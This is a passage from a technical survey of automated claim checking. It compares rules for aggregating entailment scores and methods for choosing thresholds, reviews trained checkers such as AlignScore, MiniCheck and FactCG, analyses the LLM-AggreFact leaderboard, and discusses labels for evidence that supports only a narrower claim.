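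The maximum rule relies on a single passage to settle the claim, so it fails when support is spread over several. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, measured this with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a model trained to decide whether a document supports a claim. They ran it on whole documents and then on 500-token chunks, accepting a claim if any chunk supported it. When chunking separated word pairs that the claim shared with the document, the verdict changed from supported to unsupported for more than 10% of claims on eight of 11 datasets. The opposite change stayed below 5%.

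The maximum is also sensitive to stray high scores. If each irrelevant sentence has a 1% chance of wrongly scoring above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a document of 33 irrelevant sentences has a 28% chance of appearing to support the claim, and one of 100 has a 63% chance. Dey and Collomosse, who use the highest entailment and contradiction scores as one signal among several, caution that a high score in a large pool of evidence may only reflect matching words.

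The mean has the reverse problem, because irrelevant passages dilute the decisive one. The relevance-weighted sum in the table avoids this by leaving out the neutral probability, so unrelated passages add almost nothing to either side. But it assumes that at least one passage is relevant to the claim.

Laban and colleagues replaced the maximum with a learned rule in one version of SummaC, their sentence-by-sentence method. For each summary sentence, the rule sorts the entailment scores into H bins of equal width and computes

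score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w_H b_H,

where b is the number of document sentences in a bin and w is that bin's learned weight. With five bins, the scores 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 become the counts 2, 0, 1, 0 and 1. The actual model has 50 bins and learned its weights from 10,000 of FactCC's rule-made examples. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4% on six datasets, compared with 72.1% for the maximum. The learned rule depends less on a single extreme score, but it makes a verdict harder to trace to one sentence. And because the bins hold counts, irrelevant sentences can still change the score by adding to the lowest bin.

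### When passages disagree

None of the four rules in the table handles the correction well. The top-passage rule misses it. The maximum rule reverses its verdict because 0.95 is greater than 0.94, a difference too small to mean anything. The mean and the weighted sum return "not established", although there is plenty of evidence and the sources disagree.

One remedy is to weigh the quality of the evidence on each side. *CoVer* (2026) averages four ratings for each piece of evidence, including how well its names, dates, places and numbers match the claim and how much factual content it has. It then adds up these averages separately for supporting and refuting evidence, so a headline that only repeats a rumour adds little to its side's total.

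Another approach is to make disagreement a separate verdict. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* does this for numerical claims, though it combines a language model's reasoning traces rather than passages. It groups the traces by verdict (true, false or conflicting), scores each group from its five best traces plus a small bonus for the number of traces, and chooses the group with the highest score.

A simpler option for entailment scores is to report a conflict whenever the maximum E and the maximum C both pass the threshold. In the example, this would flag the correction, but a person would still have to decide that it supersedes the original report.

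### Combining the parts of a claim

A claim that joins its parts with "and" has support only if every part does. Suppose p₁, …, p_m are the probabilities that the evidence supports each of m parts. The probability P that it supports all of them must lie within these limits:

max(0, p₁ + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P ≤ min(p₁, …, p_m).

The minimum rule takes the lowest part score, which is the upper limit on the probability that every part is supported. The product rule, p₁ × … × p_m, is exact if the parts are independent. For ten parts at 0.95 each, the limits are 0.50 and 0.95 and the product is 0.60. The parts of one claim often depend on the same passages, so the product tends to be too low. Long claims can therefore fail even when every part looks well supported.

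The minimum does not shrink in this way, but a single classifier error can cause the whole claim to be rejected. If a classifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported parts, and its errors are independent, 40% of fully supported ten-part claims will be rejected.

Averaging the parts is more lenient, sometimes too lenient. In the SummaC example from the previous section, the best scores for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.67, which would pass a threshold of 0.5 even though the article does not support the third sentence. Laban and colleagues still found that the mean worked better than the minimum. Both rows below first take the maximum or mean over document sentences.

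| Rule over document sentences | Then minimum over summary sentences | Then mean | Then maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 68.8% | 72.1% | 69.1% |
| Mean | 60.5% | 62.8% | 62.0% |

This is surprising, since one wrong sentence should make a summary inconsistent. The likely reason is that the lowest score is often a classifier error. The splitting test in *MiniCheck*, which required support for every part, also showed little benefit from strictness, with changes in balanced accuracy ranging from −3.3 to +1.2 points across eight checkers.

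The strict rule also magnifies errors when developers apply it to whole responses. On summaries of interviews, Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 points and the share of responses containing at least one such claim by up to 29.8 points.

### Choosing a threshold

Most of these rules produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Developers usually try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the highest balanced accuracy or F1. Laban and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each of their six datasets, using examples from that dataset. Someone checking a new kind of text may have no labelled examples for choosing a threshold.

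*MiniCheck* reports balanced accuracy on ten datasets, first with a threshold tuned for each dataset and then with the midpoint of each checker's score range as the threshold. The difference between the two results shows how much the tuning helps.

| Checker | Tuned for each dataset | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC, learned histogram | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| SummaC, maximum then mean | 70.4% | 67.9% |
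| AlignScore, trained on 4.7 million examples | 72.2% | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 75.1% | 74.7% |

The learned histogram outperforms the simpler SummaC rule when thresholds are tuned, but scores almost six points lower when they are not. Anyone who uses either method as a baseline should state how they set the threshold, because that choice can reverse the ranking.

Using a threshold tuned on other datasets can be even worse. Chandler, Surve and Su (2024), in *Detecting Errors through Ensembling Prompts (DEEP)*, tested this on four sets of summaries, tuning the threshold for each on the other three. The learned histogram scored between 45.2% and 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

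The same score means different things in different kinds of text. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) compared summaries from two news collections, CNN/DM and XSum. Every metric whose thresholds the paper examined needed a higher threshold on CNN/DM than on XSum. XSum summaries rephrase the article more, so even correct ones get low scores. CNN/DM summaries stay closer to the article's wording, and a small departure from it may be an error.

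Chandler and colleagues suggest summary length as another cause, though they did not test it. Averaging makes this plausible. If one sentence scores 0 and the others score 1, the mean is 0.67 for a three-sentence summary and 0.90 for a ten-sentence one, so a threshold of 0.8 catches the error only in the shorter summary. Chandler and colleagues also mention differences in the proportion of faulty summaries, which would shift the best threshold for accuracy or F1 but should not shift it for balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally.

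The right threshold also depends on its purpose. Godbole and Jia estimated how often various systems made unsupported claims in four sets of generated answers and summaries. With the default threshold of 0.5, the estimates were off by an average of 3.0 to 15.4 points, depending on the set. They then tuned the threshold on one system's output and applied it to the others. Tuning it to match the true rate of unsupported claims reduced the average error to between 1.9 and 6.0 points, while tuning it for balanced accuracy raised the error to between 10.2 and 20.2.

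### The SciFact and CliniFact study

Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues show that a rule and its threshold can largely determine a result. They compare an entailment classifier with three open language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 2,035 claims from two datasets.

| Dataset | Claims | Supported | Contradicted | Without enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 448 | 296 | 152 | 0 |
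| CliniFact | 1,587 | 562 | 0 | 1,025 |
| Both | 2,035 | 858 | 152 | 1,025 |

CliniFact pairs claims from clinical trial protocols with published abstracts. *CLSGen* (2026) describes the CliniFact task as deciding whether the abstract gives positive support, and CliniFact has no label for contradiction. Every contradicted claim in the combined set therefore comes from SciFact, and every claim without enough evidence comes from CliniFact.

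For each claim, a search selected the five most relevant sentences from the source. The classifier, a DeBERTa-v3 model trained on MultiNLI, FEVER-NLI and ANLI, scored each sentence separately, while the language models received all five together. None of the models were trained on the evaluation datasets.

Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues combined the classifier's scores with the relevance-weighted sum and a threshold of 0.52:

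E = Σ rᵢeᵢ / (Σ rᵢeᵢ + Σ rᵢcᵢ), C = 1 − E.

The rule leaves out the neutral probability so that four unrelated sentences cannot outweigh one that supports the claim. But the scores for support (E) and contradiction (C) then always add up to 1, so both can be below 0.52 only if E is between 0.48 and 0.52. The rule can therefore answer "not enough evidence" only when support and contradiction are almost tied, no matter how small their original probabilities are.

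Suppose the five sentences have little to do with the claim, and their weighted average probabilities are 0.0165 for entailment, 0.0135 for contradiction and 0.97 for neutral. The rule computes

0.0165 / (0.0165 + 0.0135) = 0.55

and answers "support". The classifier had put 97% of its probability on neutral. One real CliniFact claim was almost identical, with 97% neutral and E = 0.551, and all three language models correctly answered "not enough evidence". Another had 96% neutral and E = 0.517. There the rule answered "not enough evidence", and the correct label was "support".

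A higher threshold would make such errors rarer but would not remove the cause. Probabilities of 0.0095 and 0.0005 give E = 0.95.

The tuning data could not reveal the problem. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues chose the rule and threshold on 166 SciFact claims, 108 supported and 58 contradicted, after removing 110 claims that had no evidence, so every answer of "not enough evidence" counted as an error. The relevance-weighted sum scored highest, with a macro-F1 of 0.724 over the two remaining labels, compared with 0.645 for the maximum and 0.571 for the top passage. The maximum and top-passage rules can give that answer when every probability is low, which could only lower their scores on this data. The maximum rule would have answered the 0.97 example correctly if all five sentences had those probabilities, since 0.0165 is far below its threshold of 0.50.

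| System | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 when fused with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not enough evidence" | 50.4% | 0.22 | |
| Entailment classifier | 37.4% | 0.3157 | |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2% | 0.6388 | 0.5991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1% | 0.7204 | 0.6730 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80.8% | 0.7937 | 0.7392 |

The classifier's accuracy on SciFact was 0.743, within the language models' range of 0.70 to 0.78, but on CliniFact it was 0.270, against 0.79 to 0.84 for the language models. The classifier system gave a definite verdict on 978 of the 1,025 claims that lacked enough evidence, calling 447 supported and 531 contradicted.

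For 61.5% of those 978 claims, or about 600, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral. A rule that returned "not enough evidence" in all such cases would correct these errors and raise overall accuracy to at most 67%. The actual accuracy would be lower, because the rule would also mislabel some supported claims that the system now labels correctly. This rule would therefore not make the classifier as accurate as the language models, though a better-tuned one might come closer.

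The SciFact figure also isn't a clean measure of the classifier. Because the claims with no evidence were removed, a language model is wrong every time it withholds a verdict, while a rule that is almost never able to withhold one isn't penalized for that limitation.

The 0.48 gap in macro-F1 between the classifier and Qwen3 therefore reflects the aggregation rule, its tuning data and the choice of datasets as well as the classifier. A rerun could separate these factors with little extra work, because Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues stored the classifier's probabilities for every sentence. It would reuse those probabilities and change only the rule, answering "not enough evidence" unless the highest entailment or contradiction probability reached a threshold. The threshold would have to be set on a set of claims that covers all three labels, such as SciFact's removed development claims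 and some CliniFact claims kept out of the test. Any improvement would then be due to the rule and its tuning.

Two more tests would explain more of the gap. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues also dropped 284 no-evidence claims from the part of SciFact they used for testing, and scoring these claims would show whether the classifier's trouble with missing evidence is specific to CliniFact. Joining the five sentences into one premise would show how much the classifier loses by scoring them separately, which the language models did not have to do.

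### Why the fusion failed

Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues expected the classifier to make the language models more reliable. Their fused system answered "support" or "contradict" only when the classifier and the language model both gave that answer, and "not enough evidence" whenever they disagreed. Fusion lowered macro-F1 for all three language models, as the table shows. With Qwen3, it corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 correct ones.

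Accuracy fell by 17–19 points on SciFact and by 1–3 points on CliniFact. Every SciFact claim in the test was either supported or contradicted, so turning a disagreement into "not enough evidence" always produced an error.

The classifier and Qwen3 agreed on only 30.8% of claims, but when they agreed, they were right 91.2% of the time, compared with 80.8% for Qwen3 alone. The classifier was also right on 190 claims that Qwen3 got wrong. Always picking the correct model of the two would give a macro-F1 of 0.834. This is an upper limit, since it requires knowing the answer, but it leaves room for a method that considers each model's confidence, such as a cascade, which passes only uncertain cases to a second model. These results count against treating every disagreement as missing evidence, especially when one of the models almost never predicts missing evidence.

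### Averages that miss unsupported claims

Averaging sentence scores can hide a summary's most serious error. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had three language models each summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small DeBERTa-v3 classifier scored each summary sentence against the trial record. The main measure was the mean entailment probability over the sentences. Williams also computed the mean contradiction probability and the share of sentences with an entailment probability above 0.5.

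One annotator rated 51 outputs from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful) on six aspects of faithfulness. Unsupported claims were the most serious problem, with an average rating of 1.55. The mean entailment score had a correlation of +0.304 with the overall human rating, but −0.058 with the rating for unsupported claims (p = 0.686). The other two measures did not correlate with that rating either.

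The second correlation is imprecise because there are so few outputs. Its confidence interval, calculated with the method Williams used for the study's other intervals, is about −0.33 to +0.22, so a modest relation is possible. Because there was only one annotator, we also can't tell how far another person would have agreed with the ratings.

According to Williams, a plausible invented sentence can receive a normal entailment score because it does not contradict the record. That would explain a failure of the contradiction score, but an entailment score should be low for any sentence the record neither supports nor contradicts, however plausible.

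Averaging is a more likely part of the explanation. Suppose seven sentences of a summary score 0.9 and an eighth, which is invented, scores 0. The mean is 0.79. A faithful summary that rephrases the record more freely and scores 0.7 on every sentence has a lower mean. Ranking by the lowest sentence score would put the faithful summary first, but Williams did not test this.

The classifier also gave low scores almost everywhere. The mean for each language model was between 0.160 and 0.251, although the annotator's ratings averaged 2.29 out of 3 for factual accuracy and 2.73 for the handling of statistics. If supported sentences score nearly as low as invented ones, no aggregation rule can separate them. The scores may be low because the classifier received the whole trial record as its premise, which is much longer than the premises in most NLI data.

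The study's other main result was that giving the language models related research abstracts raised the mean entailment score by 0.0125, a small but statistically significant gain (p < 0.0001). Since the score did not track unsupported claims in the annotated sample, the gain is not evidence that the abstracts made such claims less common.

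## Checkers trained on document-claim pairs

A grounded claim checker is trained on documents paired with claims, the same kind of input it receives in use. It usually returns a single probability that the document supports the claim. FactCC was an early example, and rules generated the errors in its training claims. Later designs differ mainly in where their training pairs come from.

### Why general NLI data was not enough

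One reason to train checkers on document-claim pairs was that the premises in NLI data are short. They average 17.5 words in WANLI, one of the NLI datasets that Agarwal (2024) used to train checkers in *Zero-shot Factual Consistency Evaluation Across Domains*. Documents in *MiniCheck*'s test sets average between 100 and 1,841 words, depending on the dataset.

Generated sentences also tend to assert several things at once. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a summary of an interview about flight delays. According to the summary, some airlines argue that weather and labor problems are beyond their control, "but experts disagree". In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse for weather but rejects it for labor. To catch the error, a checker has to separate the two causes and combine remarks by two speakers.

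Adding NLI data improved claim checking much less than adding synthetic pairs made for the task. Flan-T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, reached an average balanced accuracy of 59.9% on ten datasets after training on 21,000 ANLI pairs, and 61.4% after training on all 163,000. Adding 14,000 synthetic pairs to the 21,000 ANLI pairs raised accuracy to 74.7%. However, the model trained on the 21,000 ANLI pairs alone reached 69.1% when the threshold was tuned for each dataset, so much of the synthetic data's apparent benefit came from making the model's scores work with a standard threshold.

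Most datasets of real, human-labelled errors serve as tests, so developers have converted data from other tasks or generated their own training pairs.

### AlignScore: one function from many tasks

AlignScore, published in 2023, is trained on data converted from seven tasks, as Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) describe in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency*. The tasks are NLI, fact verification, paraphrase detection, semantic similarity, question answering, information retrieval and summarization. Each example becomes a context, a claim and a label. In question answering, for instance, the passage is the context, and a language model turns the question and answer into a statement.

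Depending on the original dataset, a label is binary (aligned or not aligned), three-way (aligned, contradictory or neutral), or a number from 0 to 1. AlignScore is a RoBERTa encoder with a separate output for each type of label. It splits the document into chunks of about 350 tokens and the generated text into sentences. It then scores each sentence against every chunk, using the probability of "aligned" from the three-way output, and averages the sentences' highest scores. SummaC's simpler version combines scores in the same way.

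AlignScore's training set had 4.7 million examples, many of them poor. Question-answering datasets often contain only correct answers, so its developers had a model generate wrong ones. Some of these matched the correct answer, which put true claims among the negative examples. Wang and colleagues removed such cases and dropped four datasets. RoBERTa trained on the remaining 452,000 examples had an average AUC of 84.1%, compared with AlignScore's 83.2%, so about nine-tenths of the original data was unnecessary. Their final model scored 86.4%, but it also used a stronger base model and extra synthetic examples.

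Those extra examples targeted errors in names and numbers. AlignScore gave 0.97 to a claim that misspelled Marie Louise as "Mari Louze". Its score for a correct claim about mountain heights fell from 0.98 to 0.02 when "2,000 ft" became "2000 ft". The new model gave 0.44 to the claim with the misspelled name and 0.86 to the one without the comma.

### MiniCheck: removing one necessary fact

MiniCheck's training pairs are built so that a claim needs several pieces of evidence and loses its support if one is missing. The first of its two construction routes starts from about 400 human-written claims in Wikipedia and generates documents for them:

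1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish the fact together but not separately.
3. GPT-4 writes a news-style paragraph that includes all these sentences without stating the conclusion. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes more paragraphs, each omitting one sentence. It then checks whether the fact still follows from the other sentence in the pair and the claim's other facts. If it does, the program discards the paragraph.
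5. GPT-3.5 merges different subsets of the facts into shorter claims. Each shorter claim is labelled "unsupported" for a document only if it includes the fact that the document no longer establishes.

One claim is that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. The full document gives the number of people and the fact that a renovation doubled the stadium's capacity from 1,500.

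| Document | Whole claim | Over 5,000 were staying there | Capacity was 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Without the doubling | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the former capacity | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| Without the number of people | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported |

Every claim in the table appears with both labels, so a classifier cannot learn the label from the claim's wording alone. The symmetric FEVER test used the same principle.

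The second route starts from about 300 real news articles, so that the documents resemble those a checker will meet in use:

1. A program divides each article into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each summary into facts and merges subsets of them into shorter claims.
3. The program removes one sentence at a time from the chunk, and GPT-4 checks every fact against what is left. A claim counts as supported only if all its facts pass.
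4. GPT-4 also checks the facts against the article's other two chunks, which may contain the same information in different words.

Each route produced about 7,000 pairs. To check the automatic labels, three of MiniCheck's developers labelled 40 pairs from each route and agreed on a final answer for each. The automatic labels matched these answers for 80% of pairs from the first route and 78% from the second. Many disagreements involved inferences that reasonable readers could accept or reject.

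The careful construction still mattered. For comparison, the developers had GPT-4 either write supporting and unsupporting documents directly or insert errors into correct summaries. A model trained on the summary data scored below chance on held-out pairs from the first route.

The best of the three models in *MiniCheck*, the Flan-T5-large version, scored 74.7% on ten datasets. GPT-4 scored 75.3% on the same datasets but cost more than 400 times as much.

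### FactCG: longer chains of facts

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) argued in *FactCG* that MiniCheck's synthetic claims were still too simple. They had GPT-4o represent each document as a graph in which the nodes are people, things or places and the links are relations between them. A claim's number of hops is the number of connected relations it uses. They compared claims from MiniCheck's second route with supported claims that language models wrote for three tasks in the RAGTruth dataset.

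| Hops | Descriptions of data | News summaries | Answers to questions | MiniCheck's second route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.6% | 42.7% | 51.1% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 32.1% | 36.6% | 32.9% | 22.6% |
| 3 or more | 25.2% | 20.6% | 16.1% | 6.4% |

Graphs also let researchers choose how complex a new claim is. Suppose a document states that Ruiz founded the company Norvane, that Norvane owns a plant in Leeds, and that the plant makes turbine blades. A program selects this chain of three relations, and GPT-4o writes a claim that covers all of them: "A company that Ruiz founded makes turbine blades in Leeds." To create an unsupported pair, GPT-4o removes one randomly chosen relation from the document, such as Norvane's ownership of the plant.

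Lei and colleagues made 2,068 pairs this way and another 14,646 from existing questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They added both sets to MiniCheck's training data. They point out that no language model decides the labels. However, a label is correct only if GPT-4o has removed every trace of the relation. That is a real risk, because when GPT-4 wrote documents with a sentence missing for MiniCheck, 53% of them still supported the claim and had to be discarded.

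With DeBERTa-v3-large as the base model, FactCG averaged 77.2% on eleven datasets, compared with 74.1% for MiniCheck and 75.9% for GPT-4o. The two trained checkers had thresholds tuned for each dataset, and each result comes from a single run.

Lei and colleagues also tested whether the checkers combined facts. They selected supported claims that needed at least two evidence sentences, then removed one of those sentences from the document. A checker passed if it accepted the claim with the full document and rejected it with the shortened one. FactCG passed on 33.9% of the claims, MiniCheck on 26.5% and AlignScore on 13.9%. Even FactCG still accepted 55% of the claims it had accepted with the full document. A checker can therefore have a high benchmark average and still accept many claims on partial evidence.

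### HHEM: ranking language models

Vectara, a company that sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, uses its checker HHEM to rank language models. The models summarise supplied documents, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM classifies as unfaithful to the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that on 22 October 2026 the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%.

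Such a rate depends on the checker's errors as well as the language model's:

measured rate = r × u + (1 − r) × w,

where r is the true share of unfaithful summaries, u is the share of those that the checker catches, and w is the share of faithful summaries that it wrongly rejects. Suppose two language models each write 5% unfaithful summaries and the checker catches 67% of them. If it wrongly rejects 4% of the first model's faithful summaries and 8% of the second's, the measured rates are 7.2% and 11.0%. Differences in writing style could cause this, since entailment scores tend to be lower for summaries that rephrase their source more. HHEM's ranking alone therefore cannot establish that newer models invent more.

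### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

Most grounded claim checkers are evaluated on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of human-labelled datasets. *MiniCheck* introduced it with ten datasets and about 13,000 test claims. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, RAGTruth was added later as the eleventh dataset. The test set now has 29,320 claims, each paired with a document and labelled supported or unsupported.

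| Dataset | Source of the claims | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of BBC articles | 558 | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetB | Summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with cited pages | 358 | 69% |
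| REVEAL | Steps in language models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic facts from language models' answers | 1,566 | 76% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to questions from experts | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and descriptions of data | 16,371 | 8% |

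The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy for each of the eleven datasets and averages the results with equal weight, so small datasets have a large influence relative to their size. RAGTruth contains 56% of the claims but contributes one-eleventh of the score. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises the average by 100 / (57 × 2 × 11) = 0.08 points. Catching one more unsupported claim in RAGTruth raises it by less than 0.004 points.

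Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger MiniCheck model from Bespoke Labs, led the leaderboard in 2024 with 77.4%. When Hobbs and Hinson recorded it in November 2026, decision models held the top five places.

| Model | Company | Parameters | Average | AggreFact-CNN | WiCE | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.45% | 67.6% | 87.1% | 60.4% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0% | 67.3% | 85.8% | 59.0% |
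| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7% | 65.5% | 87.1% | 60.6% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | Not listed | 78.7% | 67.2% | 83.9% | 59.9% |
| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | Not listed | 78.5% | 63.9% | 82.7% | 60.2% |

The five averages are within about one point of each other. First and second place differ by 0.45 points, which a system could gain by correctly classifying about six more of the unsupported claims in AggreFact-CNN. The leaderboard gives no confidence intervals, but the one Hobbs and Hinson calculated for their own system was about two points wide, so the order of the top five is uncertain.

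Progress has also been uneven. GPT-4 scored 59.2% on ExpertQA in 2024, and the five leaders now score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Errors in the human labels, which a later section examines, may partly explain why scores have barely changed.

### How decision models check claims

A decision model takes a question and a list of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. For claim checking, the input contains the document and the claim, the question is whether the document supports the claim, and the possible answers are yes and no. Companies also use decision models to route requests and classify what users want.

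An entailment classifier's labels are fixed during training, whereas a decision model takes its labels from each request. A user could therefore offer "supports", "contradicts" and "supports only a narrower claim" as options. LLM-AggreFact tests only yes-or-no labels, so its scores don't measure how well the models would handle those three options.

Hobbs and Hinson used two unnamed commercial decision models in a larger system and also scored each model alone on the full test set. Averaged over the datasets, the models accepted 89% and 88% of supported claims but caught only 67% and 66% of unsupported ones. Their false-verification rates were therefore about one-third, despite balanced accuracies near 78%.

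GauntletScore, the full system, splits claims into parts, runs both models on each part and adds a third model when the first two do not both confidently classify a claim as supported. It scored 79.51%, which was 1.66 and 2.17 points more than the two trained decision models scored alone on the same claims. About half the lead over the better decision model came from AggreFact-CNN, where GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims and the decision model caught 21. Without that dataset, that lead was 0.90 points. Hobbs and Hinson, who own the company that sells GauntletScore, note that a different prompt might have improved the decision models' scores.

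### A small checker that writes its reasoning

A checker can write a short argument before its verdict instead of only returning a probability. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 3 to do this. GPT-4o-mini wrote an argument and a verdict for each of the 30,400 claims in LLM-AggreFact's development set. The training data were the 24,100 cases in which its verdict matched the human label.

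ThinknCheck scored 78.1% on the test set, compared with 77.4% for the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck. Part of the difference may be because ThinknCheck was trained on claims from the same eleven datasets as the test set, while MiniCheck was trained on synthetic data.

When Rao and colleagues trained the same model without the written arguments, it scored only 57.5%. This large drop is weak evidence that small checkers need to write out their reasoning. FactCG has fewer parameters and writes no reasoning, but it averaged 77.2% with tuned thresholds. The version without arguments also scored 21.7% on SciFact, where giving the same answer every time would score 50%. A score so far below chance suggests a fault in that version's training or output, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of reasoning.

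Users can still inspect a verdict by reading the written argument. Accuracy was highest for arguments of medium length. With very short arguments, the checker often accepted a claim because it shared words with the document, and with very long ones it often rejected supported claims. The difficulty of the claims may explain this pattern, since harder claims tend to need longer arguments.

### Naming the error

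Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, trained a checker that quotes the relevant evidence, names the type of error, explains it and proposes a correction. It does this for each sentence of a generated text and distinguishes six types of error:

- a wrong action or relation
- a wrong person or thing
- a wrong circumstance, such as a time or place
- a wrong reference, such as a pronoun that points to the wrong person
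- a wrong logical or time link between events
- information that is absent from the document

To make the training data, language models wrote faithful summaries and then inserted one specified error at a time. Some of these errors go beyond FactCC's swaps. One turns a forecast of growth into a statement that growth occurred. Another shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue", which removes a qualification much as the broad claim about tarovine does.

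An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15,660 of these examples reached an average accuracy of 92.34% across the six error types and "no error" on 519 manually checked test examples. GPT-4o, given one worked example, scored 64.69%. The test errors came from the same procedure as the training errors, which favours the trained model. When DeepSeek-V3.2 inserted the errors instead, the trained model's score fell to 81.53%, but the best general model scored only 45.28%.

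The advantage almost disappeared on FRANK, a set of summaries in which people had labelled the errors. Because one summary can contain several types of error, Bai and colleagues scored only whether the models detected any error. Their checker scored 77.20% and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.14%. On six other yes-or-no datasets, the checker's average macro-F1 was 83.7%, compared with 81.4% for MiniCheck and 85.9% for GPT-5. The checker is therefore competitive at detecting errors, but its large lead in identifying their type was measured only on artificial errors.

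### Training for one field

Further training can adapt a checker to one field. In *FISCAL*, Sharma, Saberi and colleagues (2025) continued training the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on 14,304 synthetic finance examples. A language model extracted numerical claims from financial documents. Other steps then paraphrased the claims, summarised the documents, removed the evidence, inserted a conflicting detail, changed a value or assigned a figure to the wrong year or company. The checker returns the probability of "yes".

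| Test data | F1 before | F1 after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISCAL's own data | 67.27% | 86.43% | 58.18% | 84.98% |
| FinDVer | 59.69% | 70.53% | 45.60% | 58.40% |
| Fin-Fact | 53.14% | 60.69% | 38.55% | 47.43% |

The gain was 19 points on FISCAL's own data but 11 and 8 points on the two outside datasets. Even after training, the checker missed about 42% of the supported claims in FinDVer and more than half of those in Fin-Fact.

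Paraphrasing was the most important step on FISCAL's own data. Without it, recall fell from 84.98% to 53.03%. Sharma and colleagues found that skipping either the step that removes evidence or the step that changes values barely affected F1.

### What the label "unsupported" leaves out

Even a perfect yes-or-no checker would give the same verdict to the contradicted claim, the stroke claim and the broad claim about tarovine, although adding only the words "with type 2 diabetes" would make the broad claim supported.

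Several of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact originally used finer-grained labels. To give all eleven the same format, the benchmark counts only full support as "supported" and merges all other labels into one.

| Dataset | Original labels merged into "unsupported" |
|---|---|
| WiCE | Partially supported, not supported |
| REVEAL | Partially attributable, contradictory |
| FactCheck-GPT | Partially supported, refuted, irrelevant |
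| ExpertQA | Partial support, incomplete support |
| LFQA | Partially supported, not supported |

*MiniCheck* drops the separate label for contradictions, citing their rarity in the benchmark. This also removes partial support as a category, so a checker gets no credit for recognising that a claim is nearly right. Two systems with equal scores could therefore differ greatly in how useful they are for correcting claims.

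The checker's probability doesn't show why a claim lacks support. A score of 0.10 means that full support is unlikely, but the document could contradict the claim, omit its subject or cover a smaller group of people than the claim does. AlignScore's three-way output separates contradiction from neutral, but its final score uses only the probability of "aligned".

Some training data already contains the missing distinctions. FISCAL's generator uses one step to insert a conflict and another to remove the evidence, so it could record which step made a claim unsupported, but the checker is trained to answer "no" in both cases. Running an entailment classifier on the rejected claims would separate the contradicted claim from the broad claim and the stroke claim, but would label both of those neutral.

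## Evidence that limits a claim: relation labels beyond support and conflict

Evidence limits a claim when it supports only a narrower version of it. The tarovine report limits the broad claim because everyone in the trial also had type 2 diabetes. *CondRelBench* (Anuyah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites a real study in which having two or more births was linked to a lower risk of breast cancer only among women with a BRCA1 mutation. A summary that leaves out the mutation extends the finding to all women.

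Limiting evidence differs from four other situations, and each calls for a different response from the writer. The examples are constructed.

| Situation | Claim | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting evidence | Tarovine lowers systolic blood pressure in adults with high blood pressure. | The report | Add the condition |
| Contradiction | In the trial, tarovine lowered systolic blood pressure less than placebo did. | The report | Correct the claim |
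| Missing evidence | Tarovine reduces the risk of stroke. | The report | Look for another source |
| Partial support | In the trial, tarovine lowered systolic blood pressure and cholesterol. | The report | Delete "and cholesterol" |
| Conflicting sources | Tarovine lowers systolic blood pressure in adults with high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. | The report, and a second trial in similar patients that found no effect | Describe the disagreement |

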